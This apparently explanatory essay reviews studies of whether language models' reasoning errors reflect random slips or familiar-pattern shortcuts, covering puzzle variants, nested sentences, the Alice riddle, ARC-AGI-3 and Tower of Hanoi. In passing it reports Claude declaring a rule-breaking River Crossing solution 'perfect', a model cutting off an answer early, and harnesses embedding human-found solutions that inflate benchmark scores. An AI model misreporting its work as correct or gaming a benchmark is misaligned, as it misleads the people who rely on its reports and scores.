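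This is the clearest evidence of shortcuts in any of these experiments, because the questions got easier and most of the errors came from the familiar solution, but it doesn't explain all of the failures. Models still got between 20% and 52% of the questions wrong in the new settings. Some models may have recognised the football version, since it has the same structure as the chameleon puzzle. Some of the questions may also be less obvious than they look.

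Reasoning models generally did better on the unpuzzles than other models, and o3, released in 2025, did best. Its unpuzzle score was 13 points below its score on the famous puzzles. Later models may have closed the gap, but scores on the famous puzzles alone would not show whether they had.

### Nested sentences

The puzzle study made questions easier but kept a misleading cue. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025) varied difficulty and familiarity separately, much as the cipher study did. It used sentences with nested clauses, such as "The cat that the dog that the mouse feared chased meowed." To understand this sentence, a reader has to match each noun with its verb: the mouse feared the dog, the dog chased the cat, and the cat meowed.

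The researchers wrote 360 sentences at six depths of nesting, with 9,720 questions about them. A sentence at depth 1 has two nouns to match with verbs, and a sentence at depth 6 has seven. Half of the sentences describe plausible events. In the other half, each noun has a verb that suits a different noun, so a mailman might prescribe medicine while a doctor delivers mail. The grammar is the same in both halves.

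If errors depended only on the number of nouns and verbs to match, accuracy would fall equally for plausible and implausible sentences. A model that relied on familiar pairings would lose more accuracy on the implausible ones, because each noun's usual verb is in the sentence but is paired with a different noun. The table shows accuracy on the easiest questions, which ask who did what.

| Model | Plausible, depth 1 | Implausible, depth 1 | Plausible, depth 6 | Implausible, depth 6 | Gap at depth 6 |
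|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99.2% | 95.4% | 80.9% | 43.0% | 37.9 points |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 100.0% | 99.2% | 94.6% | 91.9% | 2.7 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.2% | 98.3% | 54.6% | 32.7% | 21.9 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 80.0% | 88.3% | 79.1% | 69.0% | 10.1 points |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 99.6% | 95.3% | 45.6% | 20.1% | 25.5 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning model) | 98.4% | 99.2% | 89.5% | 68.8% | 20.7 points |

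When they answered without thinking, all three models had little or no gap at depth 1 and a large gap at depth 6. This rules out the strict version of noisy reasoning, in which errors depend only on the operation.

The looser version, in which unfamiliar material makes each step more error-prone, also predicts a widening gap, because small differences per step multiply, but not a gap this wide. If Claude's error rates for matching each noun had stayed as they were at depth 1, the p<sup>n</sup> formula gives scores at depth 6 of about 97% on plausible sentences and 85% on implausible ones, a gap of 12 points. The actual gap was three times as large. Error rates must have risen with depth, and they rose much more when the familiar pairings were wrong.

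The gap between plausible and implausible sentences also depended on the question. On medium questions, such as counting the nouns, Claude without thinking scored 55.7% on plausible sentences and 57.4% on implausible ones at depth 6. When the question asked what a character's involvement led to, the three models did slightly better on implausible sentences across all depths (20.4%, against 14.8%). Shortcuts explain this more easily than a general loss of accuracy does, since a familiar pairing can help only when it suggests the answer.

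Thinking nearly removed Claude's gap on the easy questions, but on the medium ones it created a 13-point gap at depth 6, because the score on plausible items rose more than the other score. On the easy questions, DeepSeek-R1 was far more accurate than DeepSeek-V3 but had almost as large a gap. Extra reasoning therefore reduced errors more consistently than it reduced the effect of plausibility.

The models' chains of thought contain some direct signs of the shortcut. In one long sentence about vehicles, the bicycle "orbited" an ambulance, and the ambulance "cycled around" a train. When the question asked what the bicycle did, Gemini answered "cycled around", reasoning in its chain of thought that this made sense for a bicycle. A count of such errors would be stronger evidence than a few examples.

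Differences in verb length may also have exaggerated the gap between the two halves of the test. Many implausible sentences contain longer verb phrases, such as "took food orders from", which are harder to separate when several come in a row. A fairer test would use verb phrases of the same length in both halves.

### People are swayed by content too

Many people accept the argument "All flowers need water, roses need water, so roses are flowers" because its conclusion is true, although it doesn't follow from the premises. Psychologists call this a content effect, because the subject matter influences a judgement that should depend only on logic. A 2024 paper by Andrew Lampinen and co-authors, *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, reports the same kind of effect in language models.

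Irrelevant details affect people as well. *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 1998 experiment by Harp and Mayer, in which interesting but irrelevant details in a lesson made people worse at applying it to new problems. The paper does not compare people with models on its own test, leaving that to future work.

These findings undermine the argument that a system influenced by content can't have a general procedure, because by that standard most people couldn't reason either. But they don't show that the models' errors are noise. Content effects in people are systematic too, and the rose example looks very much like a shortcut. The comparison also doesn't show that the effects are equally large in people and models, or that they have the same cause.

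Measuring their relative size requires giving people and models the same questions. Madhusudan and colleagues tried this with 24 volunteers, but they used only one sentence for each depth and type, and only three people read each sentence. The results went up and down with no clear pattern and were too few to support their claim that people differ from models.

*LINGOLY-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used 82 problems from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, in which students work out the rules of an unfamiliar language from translated examples. The researchers respelled each language consistently, so that the same rules still solved the problem but a model could no longer recognise the words. The best scores fell from about 59% to 48%. Because the respelling removes a helpful cue and doesn't add a misleading one, the drop shows how much prior knowledge raised the original scores, not how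 easily models are misled.

On average, the models lost more than 50 points on the Japanese, Finnish and Italian problems, where they had the most prior knowledge of the language. Memorised answers were probably not the main cause, because scores fell by a similar amount on five problems that the Olympiad had not yet published.

The researchers also gave six of the easier problems to 172 people, each of whom saw either the original or the altered spelling. People did 5.7 points worse with the altered spelling, and reasoning models did 5.8 points worse on the same six problems, so a drop of that size isn't evidence that a model lacks an ability people have. The comparison may not hold for harder problems, where the models' drops were most clearly related to how widely spoken the language was.

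## Repeated trials on equally hard questions

Changing a question to make it less familiar can also make it harder, which has complicated most of the experiments so far. Another approach is to write several variants of a question that all require exactly the same work, and give each one to a model dozens of times. If the variants are equally hard, random slips should be equally common in all of them.

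The formula for the variance of a test score, applied to wordings instead of questions, separates differences between tries from differences between wordings. Let p<sub>w</sub> be the model's chance of answering wording w correctly, and let p be the mean of p<sub>w</sub> over all the wordings. For a single answer to a wording picked at random, scored 1 or 0, the total variance is

p(1 − p) = mean of p<sub>w</sub>(1 − p<sub>w</sub>) + variance of p<sub>w</sub>.

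The mean of p<sub>w</sub>(1 − p<sub>w</sub>) is the variation between tries at one wording, and the variance of p<sub>w</sub> is the variation between wordings.

Suppose two models both average 50% accuracy on four wordings of a question. The first has a 50% chance of answering correctly with every wording, so all of its variance of 0.25 comes from differences between tries. The second has a 95% chance with two of the wordings and a 5% chance with the other two. Its total variance is also 0.25, but differences between tries account for only 0.0475 of that, and the wording accounts for the remaining 0.2025, or 81%.

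Two tries were enough to separate the imaginary models with 82% accuracy, but a real model may be a mixture, so researchers need many tries to estimate p<sub>w</sub> for each wording. With 30 tries and a true chance of 50%, the standard error is 9 percentage points, so a gap of ten points between two wordings could easily be luck, unlike a gap of 90 points.

### The Alice in Wonderland problem

Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test with a riddle in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*. Alice has N brothers and M sisters. How many sisters does her brother have? The answer is M + 1, because Alice is his sister too. If she has three brothers and six sisters, each brother has seven sisters. The number of brothers doesn't affect the answer. It is an easy mistake to forget Alice and answer M.

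The researchers made four variants by changing the two numbers, keeping both at seven or below. They gave each model every variant at least 30 times with each of three types of prompt. One asked only for the answer in a set format, another also told the model to think carefully, and the third let it write only the answer.

Most models did very badly. Cohere's Command R+ and Alibaba's Qwen1.5-72B never got the riddle right. Only three models averaged more than 40% when they could write out their working: GPT-4o (59%), Claude 3 Opus (51%) and GPT-4 (48%).

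GPT-4's average is misleading, because it got one variant right nearly every time and another wrong nearly every time. It had 60 tries at each, and the pattern was the same with all three types of prompt. If GPT-4 had a 48% chance of getting each variant right, it would score 5% or less on a given variant in fewer than one in a trillion sets of 60 tries.

Asking several times and taking the most common answer would not have helped, because the most common answer on the difficult variants was wrong. The weaker models sometimes got the right number only because several mistakes cancelled out, and the researchers counted these answers as wrong after reading them. When the better models answered correctly, their reasoning was generally correct too.

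#### Ruling out simpler causes

A model might fail the riddle because it misreads the numbers, doesn't understand family relations or can't add. To check, the researchers kept the description of Alice's family and changed only the question.

| Control question | Answer | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| How many brothers does Alice's sister have? | N | Understanding that sisters share their brothers |
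| How many siblings does Alice have? | N + M | Choosing to add, and adding correctly |
| How many girls are there in total? | M + 1 | Counting Alice as a girl, and adding one |

With 60 tries at each variant, models that had scored close to zero on the riddle did well on all three controls, and the large differences between variants mostly disappeared. The question about the total number of girls is the most useful control because it has the same answer as the riddle and needs the same sum. It leaves out the change to the brother's point of view, from which Alice is one of the sisters. The errors must come from making that inference wrongly or not making it at all. Nezhurina and colleagues conclude that the models don't recognise that all the variants have the same structure.

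#### Later models

The researchers published the riddle in May 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June, got it right almost every time, and did equally well when Bob replaced Alice. But its accuracy fell sharply on a very similar, still unpublished riddle that included both Alice and Bob.

They suspected contamination, and trained Llama 3.1 8B on examples of the original riddle to see whether it would behave the same way. The model went from near zero to near perfect on most variants of the original and did well on the Bob version, but it failed the riddle with both children. Exposure to a riddle can therefore teach a model a rule that covers new numbers and a new name but little else. Whether this happened to Claude is less certain, since only about a month separated the two releases.

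Because of this risk, the researchers tested reasoning models on newer problems. One replaces Alice's brothers and sisters with male and female friends, and adds a sentence to remove ambiguity. The table compares average accuracy over six variants of this problem with scores on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult high-school competition.

| Reasoning model | AIME 2024 | Alice's friends |
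|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 64.7% | 69.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 58.8% |
| R1-Distilled-Llama-70B | 70.0% | 53.7% |
| o1-mini | 63.6% | 52.9% |
| OpenThoughts3-7B | 69.0% | 7.0% |
| R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B | 72.6% | 0.3% |

The larger reasoning models did much better than conventional ones. On this problem and two longer ones, even the largest conventional models averaged below 20%. But most reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, had large differences between variants. The exceptions were OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini, which averaged over 70% with small differences. However, the paper's introduction lists o3-mini among the models with large differences. OpenAI doesn't publish its training data, so contamination could have helped both models.

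R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B had the oddest results. It solved nearly three quarters of the competition problems but almost never solved the question about Alice's friends, which takes far fewer steps. A constant error rate per step could not produce both scores. The model might have used a shortcut or read the question in some other way every time.

### What the differences rule out

All variants of Alice's riddle need the same operations, so under the strict version of noisy reasoning a model should do about equally well on each. GPT-4 clearly didn't, so pure noise can't explain its results.

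Large, stable differences between variants show that something about the numbers matters, but not that the model is using a shortcut. It may just get certain calculations wrong. In 2026, Kim, Gu and colleagues generated very large numbers of variants from school mathematics templates. On one template, certain input values caused about 82% of the errors made by Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model. One such case required multiplying 35 by 43. A model that reliably gets this product wrong isn't making random errors, but it may still have set up the problem correctly.

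The controls rule out this explanation for Alice's riddle, where the only arithmetic is adding one to a number no larger than seven. But the study doesn't identify a cue that made some variants easy and others hard. Without one, attributing the differences to shortcuts is about as vague as saying that p depends on the numbers for some unknown reason.

Defenders of partial reasoning could more plausibly reply that GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus had the right method, and the numbers in the riddle affected whether they used it. Nezhurina and colleagues acknowledge that both models sometimes solved the riddle with fully correct reasoning, though they say the models can't use this ability robustly. Similarly, Claude solved Sotala's sliding puzzle only after a more general question had pointed it towards a search. Having the right method is a real ability, but using it only sometimes isn't noisy reasoning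 in the strict sense, because the main fault is in choosing the method.

The small number of variants is also a key limitation, as the researchers acknowledge. Four variants are enough to show that the numbers can matter a great deal, but far too few to estimate how often a model would go wrong on simple questions in general.

### The ceiling and the floor

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) is a much broader test of 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter in each word of a neon sign.

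The researchers, who work at Google, distinguish a model's ceiling from its floor. The ceiling is what a model can do at its best, which most benchmarks measure by using harder and harder tasks and sometimes by allowing several attempts. The floor is what it can do every time. For a model with a chance p of answering a question correctly on each independent try,

chance of at least one success in k tries = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>,

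chance of success on all k tries = p<sup>k</sup>.

If a model has an 80% chance of answering a question correctly on each of four independent tries, it has a 99.8% chance of being right at least once and a 41% chance of being right every time. The same model can therefore look almost perfect by the first measure and poor by the second.

The exam's questions come in families of four close variants, which test whether a model stays correct across repeated tries and small changes to the question. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When scored by family, all five reached 100% if one success in four was enough. If they had to be consistent across tries and variants, they averaged 85.8%, with scores from 80.5% to 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between these two family scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

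Random slips could explain most of the drop from about 97% to 86%, so the drop alone isn't a sign of shortcuts. A model that slipped at random on 3% of its answers would get four in a row right only 89% of the time. The family score also combines two kinds of variation that the Alice study kept apart, since a model can fail a family by slipping occasionally on one question or by getting one variant wrong every time. Kelly and colleagues separately measure repeated tries at a single question, and comparing that measure with the family score better shows how much the variants matter.

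#### How the questions were chosen

The exam began with examples of silly mistakes that people had posted on social media. The researchers then wrote new questions of the same kinds and kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. Each question also had to be simple to explain and solvable without expert knowledge, and it had to be surprising for a leading model to fail it.

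This selection makes sense for a test meant to find weaknesses, but the results don't measure how often models fail at easy tasks in general. The selection also doesn't show that the failures are systematic. Five models with four tries each make 20 attempts per question, and if every attempt had an independent 3% chance of error, 46% of questions would still produce at least one mistake and pass the filter.

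Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Longer reasoning helped far less with these questions than with text and symbols, perhaps because a model can't recover a detail it missed in the picture. A model that misreads a picture may still reason correctly about what it thinks the picture shows, so the exam is better evidence about reliability than about reasoning.

#### What the mathematical proofs add

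The hardest problems that language models can solve have meanwhile become extremely hard, a contrast that Kelly and colleagues draw in their introduction. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, as Understanding AI reported. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Claude had no existing proof to recite, and even if it worked from familiar pieces, it had to fit them together validly to pass the check. This meets the Apple team's own definition of reasoning as logical steps towards a new goal, so the claim that language models don't reason at all is no longer tenable. But the finished proof doesn't show how many of Claude's attempts were wrong. Most questions that people ask a model have no such checker, but when there is one, a system can discard its mistakes and try again.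 Even a model with a fairly high error rate can then end up with a perfect proof.

### Failures in unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of simple video games with no instructions. A player has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal by trying things. People with no special training solved all 135 games, but every leading model scored below 1% when the benchmark came out in March 2026.

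Those scores measure how efficiently a model completes each level, not the percentage of games it solves. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the score for a level is the ratio of the number of moves a good human player needed to the number the model needed, squared and capped at 1. If the person needed 10 moves and the model needed 100, the model scores 1% for that level even though it completed it.

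The foundation also read what the models wrote as they played. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* draws on 160 recorded attempts by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which scored 0.43% and 0.18%. One common error, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, was to mistake a new game for Tetris, Frogger, Pong or another well-known game that worked quite differently. GPT-5.5 decided that one game about combinations of keys might be Breakout, with bricks at the top and a paddle, and spent its moves following the wrong rules.

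Success could be misleading too. Claude Opus 4.7 completed the first level of one game in 37 moves by acting on the wrong theory that clicking would teleport its character. The game was about pushing and matching shapes, but the first level was simple enough for the wrong theory to work. Opus treated its success as confirmation, carried the theory into the second level and never recovered, which a score for the first level alone would not have shown.

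These mistakes look like shortcuts, since a loose resemblance suggested familiar rules and the models didn't check whether those rules applied. But this evidence is observational. To show that the resemblance to Breakout caused the failure, someone would have to redraw the game without changing its rules, much as the rewritten unpuzzles changed the setting but kept the logic. What a model writes may also differ from what determines its moves.

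#### Forgetting between moves

Some of the failures may simply have come from the test setup. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, a later model, scored 7.8% in OpenAI's tests with the official setup, which discarded its reasoning after every move. It scored 38.3% when OpenAI kept its reasoning and summarised older material instead of cutting it off.

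In one game, Opus 4.7 learned that one action rotated a container and another poured paint, but it never combined the two facts to copy the target picture. No leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level of that game. In OpenAI's own setup, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Sol is a different model from a different company, so its success doesn't prove that Opus failed because it forgot. But a model that can't remember its earlier conclusions will often seem unable to combine them.

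Scores have since risen so much that the error analysis describes an earlier generation of models. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it saved, and 99.9% when the setup also preserved its reasoning. It described the games as sets of logical rules, invented a shorthand for planning its moves, and used fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% in December, also with a special setup.

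The headline *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) is a little unfair in crediting Astra's higher score to the harness, the software that connects a model to the games. Some harnesses contain solutions that people have worked out for a particular game. With one of these, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the harness's designers knew but zero on an unfamiliar one. But OpenAI's setup only helped Astra retain its own reasoning. Chollet accepts general settings of this kind if they are available to every user and were not made for the benchmark.

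High scores on these games may not carry over to others. Developers have known the format of ARC-AGI-3 since March, and could train models on similar puzzles without using the test itself. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a private set of puzzle games called Witness, on which Claude Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor than it had on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than the older Opus 4.8 on another that combined rules in a less familiar way. Guanghan Ning, who created Witness, thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, although the test can't show what Anthropic trained on.

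## Problems made harder by adding steps

Small per-step error rates barely lower accuracy on short problems, so researchers have lengthened problems while keeping each step simple. If accuracy then falls faster than the p<sup>n</sup> model predicts, the later steps may be harder, one error may lead to others, or the language model may have changed its method.

### Extra clauses

Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote easier and harder versions of their school mathematics templates. In one standard question, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, and the task is to find the price of a 60-minute call. The easier version leaves out the price drop. A harder version adds a second drop, to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, and the hardest also takes 25% off any bill above $10.

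The table shows average accuracy, with the standard deviation across 50 versions of each test in brackets.

| Model | One clause removed | Standard | One clause added | Two clauses added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 87.6% (2.0) | 82.1% (3.4) | 64.8% (5.4) | 44.8% (6.3) |
| GPT-4o | 94.4% (1.6) | 94.9% (1.9) | 93.9% (2.6) | 88.0% (3.4) |
| o1-preview | 93.6% (1.7) | 92.7% (1.8) | 95.4% (1.7) | 94.0% (2.4) |

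The researchers saw accuracy fall faster and faster while the number of steps rose steadily, and took this as a sign that the models were not reasoning formally. But one extra clause in a question can add several steps, as they acknowledge in a footnote. The standard phone question takes four operations, the version with a second price drop takes seven, and the hardest version about ten.

If Phi-3.5-mini solves 82.1% of four-step problems, the p<sup>n</sup> model predicts 71% at seven steps and 61% at ten. Compounded errors would then explain more than half of its decline, even if it used the same method throughout. For GPT-4o, the predictions are 91% and 88%, and the actual scores were 94% and 88%. These estimates are rough because they assume that every template gains as many steps as the phone question.

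o1-preview didn't get worse at all. It still failed about 6% of the questions, but slips on single steps can't be the main reason, because longer questions would then have produced more failures. Faulty questions, or a few templates that it always gets wrong, would fit better.

Scores also varied more on the harder versions, as expected when a model's accuracy falls towards 50%. For a 100-question test, the binomial formula gives Phi-3.5-mini a standard deviation of 3.3 points on the easiest version and 5.0 on the hardest. The actual standard deviation rose more, from 2.0 to 6.3. The 2.0 suggests that Phi mostly failed the same templates each time on the easiest version. The 6.3 is higher than independent errors should produce on 100 questions, although they could produce it on a test of 50.

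Another result is harder to explain as noise. The team trained Phi-3.5 on 10,000 questions with one added clause, using templates that were not in the test. It got slightly better at new questions with one added clause but worse at questions with two. Training that lowered a general error rate should have helped with both. This was only one small model, though, and training on a narrow set of questions can itself hurt performance.

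### Two questions in a chain

In *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal*, Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues (2024) made problems longer by joining two GSM8K questions, so that the answer to the first became a number in the second. The resulting benchmark, Compositional GSM, has 1,200 pairs. In one pair, the model first has to work out how many female unicorns live in the Scottish Highlands, given that a third of the world's 27 unicorns live there and two thirds of those are female. The answer, six, is the size of Peter's locker in cubic inches, which the model then has to use to work out the size of Timothy's.

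A model that solves 90% of the first questions and 90% of the second questions when they are asked separately should solve about 81% of the pairs (0.9 × 0.9). Even a model that always fails the same tenth of each set would solve about 81%, provided the questions are paired without regard to which ones it finds hard. A score of 81% would therefore not be evidence for noise over shortcuts, but a lower score would show that joining the questions caused extra errors.

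Most models scored below the product of their two accuracies. The gap was largest for small models, cheap models and models trained specifically for mathematics. Across four model families, the gap was 2 to 12 times as large for the cheap version as for the expensive one, even though the two often had similar GSM8K scores. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model from Alibaba, solved over 80% of the competition problems in MATH but fewer than 60% of these school-level pairs.

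Hosseini and colleagues ruled out contamination as the main cause, because changing a number in the second questions made little difference to most models' accuracy. Instead, they found that some models missed details in the first question, such as the word "each", when a second question followed it. Models also did worse on the second question even when they had answered the first correctly, mostly when the second depended on the first. Accuracy on the second question hardly changed when the two were merely in the same prompt.

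The strict version of noisy reasoning can't easily explain this, because answering a pair takes the same operations as answering its two questions separately, plus carrying one number across. The looser version could explain it if a model makes more slips in an unfamiliar format, but that would mean the format is part of what the model learned.

When researchers trained Gemma 2 27B on GSM8K solutions, its scores on single questions and on pairs of questions both rose for the first 100 training steps. By step 400, its score on single questions had risen further, but its score on pairs had dropped. This suggests that some of the later improvement was specific to GSM8K.

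### The Illusion of Thinking

A pair of school questions takes perhaps ten steps. In a second Apple paper, *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested models on much longer problems. They used four puzzles that can be made as large as an experimenter likes without changing the rules.

| Puzzle | Task | Moves needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n discs from one peg to another, one at a time, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one | 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 |
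| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers in a row with one gap, by sliding or jumping forwards | (n + 1)<sup>2</sup> − 1 |
| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their n agents across a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own is there | 11 for three pairs |
| Blocks World | Rearrange stacked blocks, moving only the top block of a stack | Roughly proportional to the number of blocks |

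The researchers compared reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking, and DeepSeek's R1 and V3. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model had 25 attempts at each size of puzzle, and most could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. A program checked every move, and an attempt failed if it contained one illegal move.

On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and wrote less. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles. On large puzzles, the accuracy of both kinds fell to about zero, which the researchers call a collapse. They conclude that the reasoning models "fail to develop generalizable problem-solving capabilities", despite their self-checking.

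The reasoning models did more thinking as the puzzles grew. Near the size at which their accuracy collapsed, they unexpectedly began to think less, although they had plenty of tokens left. The decline was strongest in o3-mini and weaker in Claude.

Shojaee and colleagues also checked the solutions Claude tried while thinking. On easy puzzles, it often found the right solution early and then kept exploring wrong ones. In one case, it solved a two-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes three moves, and then repeated the solution six times because it found the wording of the goal ambiguous. On medium puzzles, it tended to find the right solution after several wrong ones, and it never found the right solution on the largest puzzles.

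Some failures had little to do with length. Claude failed a River Crossing puzzle with two pairs, which takes only five crossings. Three times it rejected legal positions for breaking the rule about agents, then it accepted a position that did break the rule and called the solution perfect. Claude had trouble applying this rule, since a low error rate per move wouldn't produce so many mistakes in so short a puzzle.

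The model was nearly perfect on the 31 moves of a five-disc Tower of Hanoi but failed River Crossing with three pairs, usually by about the fourth of 11 moves. The researchers suspect that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web. They may be right, but River Crossing also requires some search, while a simple rule gives every move in Tower of Hanoi. Comparing the two puzzles therefore can't separate the effect of familiarity from that of difficulty, which is why the cipher experiments used a single task.

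#### Supplying the algorithm

In another test, the prompt included a program for solving the puzzle. Accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size, on both Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping. Shojaee and colleagues found this surprising, because following a method should take less work than finding one.

We would expect this result for Tower of Hanoi if the models already knew the method and failed to carry it out, since a reminder would then add nothing. The team added Checker Jumping to meet this objection, because models probably know that puzzle less well. But the program they supplied for it is a trial-and-error search, which tries each possible move and backs up when it gets stuck. It doesn't specify which move to make, so following it step by step could easily take more work than solving the puzzle another way.

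### Replies to the puzzle study

The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), came within days. The paper, which Claude Opus mostly wrote, argues that the experiment's design caused the collapse. Its clearest point concerns River Crossing, which has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people. The Apple team had therefore marked models as failing on unsolvable puzzles. In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped those cases and pointed out that the models mostly collapsed at three pairs, where a solution exists.

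The second dispute is about output length. Lawsen estimates that a move takes about ten tokens to write, so a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for about 12 discs. The Apple team removed the larger puzzles. But eight discs take only about 2,550 tokens, and most models' accuracy had collapsed before nine. Lawsen accepts that this is far below the limit and suggests that models end their answers early even when they have room to continue. In one replication, a model wrote that the pattern continued and that it would stop there to avoid making the answer too long.

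A limit on output length would explain an unfinished list of moves, but not an illegal move early in the list. Shojaee and colleagues report that in the Tower of Hanoi with eight discs, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) describes a similar test that used at most eight discs to avoid the length problem. Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek V3.1 still reached the limit of their ability at roughly seven or eight discs.

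Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 discs. Nearly all the programs worked, although there were too few trials for a precise success rate. No model could have passed the original test at that size, since listing all 32,767 moves would take over 300,000 tokens. Shojaee and colleagues reply that programs for these puzzles are well known and probably in the training data, and that they wanted to test whether a model can follow the steps itself.

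Both points are reasonable. Writing a program for Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise, so a model could produce one from memory. But a model that can produce the general method on request doesn't lack it altogether, so its failure on eight discs must come from making mistakes in applying the method or from not using it.

The Apple team also tested whether the random choice of words causes slips in long answers. They ran DeepSeek-R1 again with the randomness turned off. It scored zero at eight discs, compared with 18.2% before, and they conclude that random sampling was not the main cause. The test is weaker than it looks because there is only one standard eight-disc puzzle, and a model without randomness should give nearly the same answer to it every time. Its score will be close to either 0% or 100%, and zero is the likelier result for a model that normally succeeds 18% of the time.

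### Does a constant error rate fit?

Each extra disc in the Tower of Hanoi roughly doubles the number of moves, so accuracy falls quickly even if the error rate per move stays constant. Suppose a model solves the seven-disc puzzle, which takes 127 moves, 80% of the time. Its error rate is then about 0.18% per move. At the same rate, it should solve the eight-disc puzzle, which takes 255 moves, about 64% of the time (0.8<sup>255/127</sup> ≈ 0.64).

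Shojaee and colleagues plot their accuracy curves without listing most of the values, but they report that R1 scored 18.2% at eight discs and collapsed at nine. If R1 solved 80% of its attempts at seven discs, its error rate per move nearly quadrupled when one disc was added. The 18.2% is uncertain. It would match 4 correct answers out of 22 if the team discarded three of the 25 attempts for their format, and the 95% confidence interval would then run from 7% to 39%. Even 39% is well below the 64% expected if the error rate per move had stayed the same.

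The drop in accuracy from eight discs to nine is less remarkable. A constant error rate per move that gives 18.2% accuracy at eight discs gives 43% at seven and 3% at nine. A model with a 3% chance of success would fail 25 attempts in a row about two times in five. A constant error rate could therefore easily produce a drop from 18% to zero that looks like a sudden collapse.

#### Correlated errors

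*A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) tested the shape of such curves with far more data, using about 200,000 prompts, eight repetitive tasks and three reasoning models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1). A constant, independent error rate fitted the results badly.

Their alternative starts from a network that knows the right procedure but has slightly wrong internal settings. At each step it should attend to only a few tokens, but it also gives a little weight to the others. Because the same flaws affect every token, these small errors tend to add up instead of cancelling out. The model writes a wrong token when the total error passes a threshold. If c is the length of the task, the predicted accuracy is

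a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc<sup>2</sup>)) / Γ(q/2).

Here r measures the level of noise, q is roughly the number of different ways to go wrong, and γ and Γ are the incomplete and ordinary gamma functions. When q is 2, the formula simplifies to a = 1 − e<sup>−1/(rc²)</sup>. The table compares this formula with a constant error rate, with both set to give 80% accuracy at seven discs.

| Discs | Moves | Constant error rate | Correlated errors, q = 2 |
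|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 95% | over 99% |
| 6 | 63 | 90% | over 99% |
| 7 | 127 | 80% | 80% |
| 8 | 255 | 64% | 33% |
| 9 | 511 | 41% | 9% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 17% | 2% |

When errors are correlated, accuracy stays almost perfect for small puzzles and then drops steeply, much as it did in the Apple study, even though the model uses the same method throughout. A steep drop is therefore not evidence that a model has stopped reasoning.

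Raju and Netrapalli ran a version of Tower of Hanoi that always had ten discs, and varied how many of the opening moves they asked for. They labelled the discs in random order so that memorised solutions would not work, and the prompt gave a simple rule for choosing each move. Accuracy still collapsed as they asked for more moves, and their formula fitted the curve. They see this as evidence that the collapse came from accumulated random errors rather than a failure of reasoning.

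A good fit can't establish this by itself, because the formula has two adjustable numbers for each model and task, and another version, in which the errors partly cancel out, fitted about as well. Changing the task gave better evidence. The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, and the researchers guessed that the model was using different methods for numbers of different lengths. When they made it follow one fixed method, the formula fitted. They also improved Gemini 2.5 Flash at multiplication by having it label each digit, which should make the right digit easier to find. With the labels, it did better than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did without them.

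#### Errors that come too early

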